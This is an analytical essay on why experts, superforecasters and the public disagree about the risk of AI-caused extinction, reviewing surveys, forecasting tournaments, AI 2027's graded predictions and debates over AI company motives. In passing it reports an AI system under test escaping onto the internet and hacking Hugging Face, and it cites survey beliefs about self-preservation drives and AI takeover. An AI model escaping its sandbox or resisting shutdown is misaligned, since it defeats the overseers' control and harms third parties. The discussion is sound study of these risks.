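People who choose to attend meetings about AI risk give much higher estimates than the researchers AI Impacts contacted. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave their estimates shortly before attending a summit on threats to human existence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), released a month later, reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question.

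| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People attending the summit, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

Selection could produce the summit's figure. Suppose one AI researcher in five would say 25% or more, and the summit attracts only the most worried two in five. Its median would then be 25%, even if the attendees knew nothing that other researchers didn't. Such selection wouldn't have to be extreme, since between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The summit's figure also covers only the 59 people who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, which could have shifted it in either direction.

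Better information could produce the same figure, if the people at the summit started out at around 5% and raised their estimates after years of studying the arguments. The survey shows what they believe, but not why they believe it or whether they are right.

The Harvard audience's high estimates are harder to explain by better information. People at a public event presumably know less about AI risk than people who lead the field, yet their median was about twice as high. Differences in the questions may have mattered. The Harvard team added a note about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and offered percentage bands instead of a blank space, while the summit's question covered only the years before 2100. The Harvard team also points out that AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey. Even so, the team lists the audience's self-selection among the likely reasons for its high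 estimates, and wording alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap with AI researchers.

### Ignorance or immersion

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew some technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

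The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Other people saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

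The table shows the average agreement with some of the statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
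| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers, academics and people in industry nearly agreed on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but disagreed much more about whether people could still turn it off. People in industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, which isn't what one would expect if they were mainly defending their employers' freedom to move fast. However, the groups were small. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, so that group probably had only seven people, and the industry averages look like the answers of 14. The gap between safety researchers and the other two groups on catastrophic risk is too large to attribute to chance, but the differences between academics and industry could be due to chance.

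Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never come across "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better communication about AI safety should start with these basic concepts. On this reading, many researchers are unconcerned because they haven't come across the arguments.

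The opposite reading is that people become convinced by spending years among others who already believe. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, an AI safety programme to which he belonged. People who apply to such a programme are probably worried already, and once there they learn its vocabulary from colleagues who share their worry. Field took his list of terms from the safety literature, so a critic who had studied AI's effects on society for twenty years could have counted as unfamiliar. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

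Neither reading explains everything. Most respondents barely knew the terms, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which would be odd if unfamiliarity simply made people dismissive. The difference AI Impacts found between people who had thought a lot about superhuman machines and people who hadn't is also much smaller than we would expect if immersion were the main source of worry.

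People who know a subject's vocabulary often believe in it, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who can name ten homeopathic remedies probably believes in homeopathy, and someone who can name ten viruses certainly believes in viruses. Field's survey can't show whether the safety researchers' worries are well founded, or whether they began to worry before or after they learned the terms.

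## Scored forecasts about AI and what they say about risk

Few old technology forecasts are precise enough to score, but people have been putting dates on human-level AI since the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed these predictions in 2012. Many put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made, and experts' dates looked much like amateurs' dates. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether the hope of escaping death leads people to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. The dates didn't fit that pattern. AI Impacts later traced part of the comparison between experts and amateurs to a spreadsheet error, which weakens the well-known finding that the two groups made similar predictions.

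Since 2022, researchers have asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same precise questions about AI. Enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the three groups' accuracy.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger and colleagues' Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or threats to humanity in general. Participants made their own forecasts and exchanged written arguments. Forecasts about 2100 could not yet be checked, so the organisers offered bonuses to people who argued persuasively and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

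The table shows median estimates. The first two rows, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cover all kinds of danger, and a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The last two rows compare superforecasters with experts on that particular danger.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
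| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. But the AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' estimate of nuclear risk was about seven times as high as the superforecasters'. So the AI industry's money and publicity probably don't explain most of the gap. Specialists in any field may come to overrate its dangers, or people who fear a danger may choose to study it.

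Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Working in AI safety is no reason to exaggerate those other risks, so a general outlook seems to explain more of this pattern than professional interest does. Some of that outlook may have come from a shared community, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% compared with 19%), which could have raised or lowered their median, depending on who left.

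### Arguments that persuaded hardly anyone

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. This could be motivated reasoning, and one participant wondered afterwards whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Others gave more ordinary explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten the details by the time any comments arrived. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in a comment thread.

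The participants most worried about AI and those least worried gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run questions. If two people expect much the same events over the next few years, neither can point to a coming event that would prove the other wrong about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a more structured debate between two camps, 22 people in total, whose forecasts of AI risk began at 20% and 0.12%.

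### The first 38 answers

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
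|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and if they amount to one question, the odds are only about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, so the results are decent but not overwhelming evidence that the AI experts understood their subject better.

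The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only on AI. They may have expected more change because they were enthusiastic about their own subject, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky that AI moved so fast.

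Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

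### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in at least one year. The tournament demonstrated their skill, but on subjects such as elections and wars. In the early rounds, the panel predicted much less AI progress than the leaders of AI companies did.

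*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with what had happened by October 2026. Benjamin Todd writes about AGI and is on the panel himself.

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a major open mathematical problem around 2054 | Hundreds of important ones solved by October 2026 |
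| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

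Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The most striking miss is the researchers' forecast about mathematics in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, as examples of what AI would have to solve. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the equations that describe how fluids move, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

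The researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think success in 2026 was possible. If they saw the same chance of success every year, a median 30 years away implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had given it 7% by the end of 2027. The panel as a whole had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which made an early success plausible but not likely. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted an early success, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, the psychologist whom Taylor had defended in 2019, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

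Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now. Short-range forecasts by people who follow AI closely have also done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey that asked respondents to forecast AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were fairly close on two other tests and about right on a fourth, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, and they had probably already seen a new OpenAI model raise the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

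The panel's superforecasters have since changed their minds more than its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040. The answers are on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' rating rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which left the two groups almost level. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Both groups see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

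This looks like learning, since the people who had been most wrong changed their forecasts most. It could also be herding, because the superforecasters could see what the experts had said. Either way, both groups still underestimated the pace of progress. In late April and early May 2026, they predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model reached three hours and six minutes.

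### The scenario that looked like alarmism

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It contains dozens of dated predictions, and its authors have publicly graded them.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

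People who grade their own forecasts can choose a flattering method, but Lifland and Kokotajlo chose one that lowered their grade. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power. Counting each prediction separately would have given them 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average, but they argued that it put too much weight on computing power. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside assessment, also gave a middling score. In April 2026, it judged that 27 of 53 predictions had come true or were on schedule and that nine were too early to test.

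The grade has risen as more results have come in. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised it to about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90% in August. Todd points out that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario projected $38 billion for its leading company.

The authors' own timelines grew longer during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought forward the date by which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large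 by then at less than 4%, even using their most aggressive model.

The forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 and published a model that turned out too slow in 2026. They would have had little reason to do either if they only wanted to raise the alarm. This is reasonable evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. In a note to the August update, the authors accept that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing. Kokotajlo was also struck that three methods of extrapolation gave him nearly the same date, but he had supplied the inputs for all three. The November update relies heavily on one estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure well above or below it. Because the authors use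 the result to argue for a pause in AI development, readers have good reason to check the inputs.

### Hype, habit or caution

Most experts forecast that AI advances would come later than they did, although critics often accuse AI experts of hype. Adding a few years to the dates AI researchers gave in 2024, to allow for hype, would have made them less accurate. Jessica Taylor, who had argued in "The AI Timelines Scam" that people were exaggerating, also underestimated AI. In 2023 she predicted that language models would probably still fail at word puzzles that people find easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records her own verdict that she was wrong.

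These misses are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them happened because AI improved unusually fast. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same experts would have seemed to overestimate AI progress. But forecasters had already seen AI beat their expectations several times, and most still adjusted too little.

The charge of hype fits company leaders better. Todd found that their forecasts were mostly slightly too early, and that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks some of the most widely publicized predictions, reports much worse results. Four of its five settled forecasts missed their deadlines, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, both by 2025. The sample is tiny, and choosing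 widely publicized predictions favors bold ones. The site also counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. For planning, a date one year too early would have been much more useful than one 28 years too late.

Early dates help company leaders attract investors and staff, so the direction of their errors fits their incentives. But people without investors also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The fourth miss in the ledger was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and he had no radiology business to promote. Incentives may have made the company leaders' dates earlier, but an error of a year or less doesn't require that explanation.

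Incentives explain the slow forecasts less well. Hardly anyone gains respect from a survey answer, so an AI researcher would have little reason to give a distant date to seem respectable. The tournament paid people for persuasive arguments and for predicting other people's views, not for distant dates. Todd's account of his own mistakes is more convincing. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible, but his forecast turned out too slow because the new trend continued.

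He also misjudged how test scores rise. Suppose AI scores 2% on a new test one year and 4% the next. Someone who expects two more points every year will forecast a score of 12% after four more years. If the score doubles every year instead, it will reach 64%. Someone could make the first forecast without any motivated reasoning, because adding comes more naturally than doubling.

Habit is the most likely explanation for the superforecasters' error on AI. They learn to start from how often something has happened before and to doubt dramatic change, which works well on most political questions. This approach also did well on the tournament's questions as a whole, where the no-change rule beat individual forecasters, but it failed on AI. Superforecasters may have formed the habit in response to incentives, since their status depends on scores that the habit usually improves, but they could have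 made this error without any stake in AI.

The same forecasters expected too much of green technology, so general caution doesn't fit the evidence. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar mixture in AI forecasts on the website Metaculus, where forecasters underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. Someone who was merely cautious, or merely promoting AI, would presumably have erred in the same direction on all three.

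### From speed to danger

The tournament found no sign that accuracy about the speed of AI is related to p(doom), which would have been a good reason to trust the more accurate forecasters' estimates. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. A weak link could have gone undetected, because few of the questions were about AI and the participants' scores were fairly close together. Still, these scores give no basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

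The results on the AI questions alone favour the experts, and the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger rested partly on expecting slow progress. When asked in the tournament to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, to a little over 1.5%. Superforecasters who now expect AGI around 2047 therefore have good reason, given their earlier answers, to be more worried than they were in 2022. That estimate is still about half the experts' 3%, and the experts would presumably have raised theirs too under the same assumption.

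The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and no test score measures either. Beliefs about AI's effects can also be separate from beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In the spring 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, yet 70% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good, compared with 58% of the experts.

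Strong forecasters also disagree. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. Some readers took this as evidence that the lower estimates were right, but predicting people's answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to several forecasters with excellent records who were more worried than the average superforecaster, including the team Samotsvety, whose members gave a 25% chance of AI taking over by 2100. The reader admitted that this sample was small and unsystematic.

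A good overall record can also hide errors on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

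### Whether a p(doom) has any basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody should base policy on these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path. AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no theory for calculating the chance that it will. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody has a record of forecasting such events to show whose judgement to trust.

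Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, uses their argument against Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. She quotes their claim that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. She adds that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number, and that such estimates rely on the expert's reputation when they should rely on data.

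In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take AGI forecasts seriously but find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

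Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a p(doom) is much less precise than it looks, and that a famous name doesn't make it more precise. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that everyone's hunches are equally good. The educated public did far worse than experts and superforecasters on the tournament's short-run questions, and Tetlock's nuclear specialists forecast better than non-specialists over 25 years. Knowledge helps with some of the judgements behind a p(doom), though nobody has shown that it helps with the final number. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies equally to low estimates, because someone who says the risk is practically zero has no past cases or theory to rely on either.

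People have to decide what to do about AI even when the risk is uncertain, and any decision treats the risk as either large enough to act on or too small. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe and would cost as much as society would pay to avoid a 0.1% chance of one. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 1%, so someone who believes the experts' 3% should support it and someone who believes the superforecasters' 0.38% should not. If the rule cost a fifth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and both should support it. A rough estimate is enough for many decisions, and it helps identify the ones where the disagreement matters.

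Sarma and colleagues suggest doing without an agreed probability. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack without first settling how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be terrible. This approach avoids false precision, but governments can't prepare for every plausible danger, and to choose between them they still have to judge how likely each one is.

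AI forecasters have no careers to protect, so their forecasts might seem free of status incentives. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, though nobody yet knows how well this carries over to less ordinary ones. The risk project that Harford describes uses such forecasters, which put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

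An AI forecaster has no shares or reputation to protect, but it learned from the writings of people who do, and it may have picked up their biases. The language models in Kauk's study put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10%, twice the AI researchers' median. The models and the researchers answered different questions, so their estimates don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to think that replacing human forecasters with AI would settle how large the risk is.

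## What individual experts' conduct reveals about their motives

Forecasters have shares and reputations to protect, but sometimes one of them gives up the shares. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Expecting people to suspect publicity, he added "This is not a marketing stunt", in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Within days, critics were arguing that such warnings were good for business.

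### What the critics alleged

The most common charge was that the warnings advertise the product. Serazio wrote that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The technology critic Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of disaster bring press coverage and impress investors. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, calls this "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

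Other critics objected that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, lists fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright. He also cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's view that existential warnings may obscure these harms, intentionally or not.

Some critics also suspected that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Amodei had asked for a slower "frontier", which the blogger Trent (2026) called "a word that sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat" in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. In *There's a Right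 Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wanted regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ball adds that a company with poor security has an obvious reason to prefer a story about a dangerous machine, a motive unrelated to investors or rivals. In July 2026 an OpenAI system under test got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and many reports said that it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the system a way out.

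Several of the critics don't question the sincerity of the people they criticise. Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, Seymour doesn't doubt it either, and Serazio says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. These critics claim that the warnings are useful to the companies, which could be true even if every warning were sincere and correct.

Ball's article goes further in its standfirst, which says that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". He complains that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon could offer only the Hugging Face incident, an example that required no inside knowledge, and that nobody asked Hubinger where his 10% came from. These are fair complaints about how the media handled the story, but "less reliable" is hard to defend as a general claim. AI experts have forecast AI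 progress better than superforecasters have, and their usual mistake was to expect too little progress. Ball has a stronger case against hopeful claims, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

### Are independent experts just as worried?

In October 2026 Alexander replied that all these corporate-plot stories are "clearly false". One of his three reasons was that experts without corporate backing are just as worried. More than half of the mostly academic researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, turned to activism in 2023 and said he regretted his life's work. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three, left Google that year.

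This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger. Alexander slightly overstates it when he says that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked for one until he resigned. Experts who are independent of the companies can also have other interests. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI alignment nonprofit, and nonprofits need donors who think the problem is serious, as Taylor argued about forecasts of early AGI. The researchers who had barely thought about AI risk provide better evidence on whether such interests drive the concern, though not on how large the risk is.

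Scientists' independent worry also doesn't explain why a company chooses to talk about extinction more than copyright. The scientists' fear could be sincere, and the marketing department could have noticed it and found it useful. There is more direct evidence against the charge that talk of extinction is meant to distract from present harms. Trent notes that in the same week Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a report on people using its own model for fraud, surveillance and hacking. A company trying to hide present harms would be unlikely to do that, although customers had committed the harms in the report.

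### Warnings from before the money

Alexander also argues that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence and human survival in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI companies answering to an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money.

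Anthropic was founded years after 2013, so the 2013 material is strong evidence that the company's shares didn't create Amodei's belief. The 2017 material is especially useful because it covers the policy he wanted as well as his fear. Karpf suspected that Amodei wanted a slower race because he was ahead, but Amodei had wanted companies to cooperate nine years earlier, when he had no company of his own.

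Seymour's article contains a partial counterargument. He notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google-owned DeepMind. If the fear helped start the business, then holding it early doesn't show that it was independent of the business. People also have less reason to re-examine an old belief once it becomes profitable. Suppose someone reasonably put the risk at 20% in 2013, and later evidence would persuade an impartial person to lower it to 10%. If a stake in the subject makes him dismiss that evidence, he will still say 20%. His statements will look consistent, but the stake will have kept his estimate at twice what an impartial person would give.

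### Would it be a good plot?

Alexander's last reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, supports this point even though he runs a rival company and thinks the warnings are wrong. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A company that tells the public its product may kill them invites bans, frightens customers and gives its own staff a reason to leave.

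Jacobin's article says instead that the talk of extinction hasn't hurt business. Anthropic sold its shares in November, two months after Coxon's resignation, and was worth about $1.2 trillion at the closing price two days later. The warnings didn't ruin the sale, but this doesn't show that they helped, because investors may have paid that much in spite of them.

The suspicion that AI companies want rules that protect them from competitors is harder to dismiss. Trent reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours. Companies that are already large could well gain from a rule that slows everybody, whether or not their leaders are sincere. The details of the rule would therefore be more informative than the leaders' motives. A rule that binds only newcomers would support the suspicion, while one that burdens the largest companies most would count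 against it.

Alexander mainly argues against the idea of a conspiracy, but motivated reasoning doesn't require one. An executive who never thinks about marketing can still find it easier to believe things that let the company carry on. So the third argument is the weakest of his three, even if it is correct.

### The more convenient belief

A high p(doom) is an awkward belief for someone who builds AI, unless they also believe that the world is safer if their own company builds it. Seymour describes this reasoning, in which the risk itself justifies building. The programmer Vitalik Buterin makes a similar complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander had defended leaving room for a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. Buterin thinks this plan is equivalent to openly trying to dominate the technology, since both rest on the belief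 that "we are the good guys".

Suppose an employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her careful company leads the race and 20% if a reckless competitor does. Her work then seems to halve the danger, so she can stay with a clear conscience. If she thought the chance was 10% whoever led, she would lose that reason for staying. She has most motive to inflate the 20%, but journalists almost always ask about the 10%. Someone can therefore be quite impartial when estimating p(doom) but still be biased about what to do next.

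People with the same fears can behave very differently. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger told Coxon that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon left, but Hubinger stayed. Staying doesn't prove that Hubinger was exaggerating, because he may disagree with Coxon about where a worried person can do the most good.

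### What three people gave up

Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is the most famous case. He was 75 and had already won most of the honours in his field, so he probably gave up less than a younger researcher would have. But leaving let him speak without harming his employer, and what he said reflected badly on his own life's work. Such a conclusion could also be attractive, since few scientists can say they helped invent the most important technology in history.

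His risk estimates have varied. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and that this would be "a reasonable number". It also quotes him from April 2024, when he put the risk above 50%. The higher figure had no time limit, which could account for some of the difference, or he may think that officials should hear a more moderate number. His resignation shows that he is worried but doesn't help us choose between his estimates.

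Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. How strongly the refusal supports his sincerity depends on how much he expected to lose. If he thought he had an even chance of losing the shares, he accepted an expected loss of $1 million to be free to speak. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His standing has since depended on that warning, so the refusal is better evidence of what he believed in 2024 than of how he has weighed evidence since.

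Coxon's sacrifice is easy to overstate. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That seems true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares could gain value if Serazio is right that warnings advertise the whole industry, or lose value if the warnings lead to strict rules. Still, he would have been much richer if he had kept quiet for two more months, and Mills notes that researchers who had resigned over safety elsewhere had presumably received their shares before leaving.

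He also weakened his own case by volunteering that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that his concern was about what competitive pressure would do later. Someone who only wanted to cause alarm would probably have left that out.

### Someone who distrusted a flattering belief

Changes of mind in the other direction get much less attention. A specialist in mathematics and computer science who had considered going into AI safety decided against it, and explained why on a forum where most readers take AI risk seriously. The writer could already expect money, respect and enjoyable work, and lacked only "cosmic significance". If AI threatened the whole future of humanity, someone with the writer's skills might save it, and the writer recognised that this prospect could easily lead to motivated reasoning.

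Language had also played a part. People imagine a "self-driving car" as a kind of driver, with intentions and judgement. Called a "pre-driven car", the same machine sounds more like a bridge, which does what its makers built it to do and fails when they overlooked something. The writer found that no argument for AI risk remained convincing when reworded this way.

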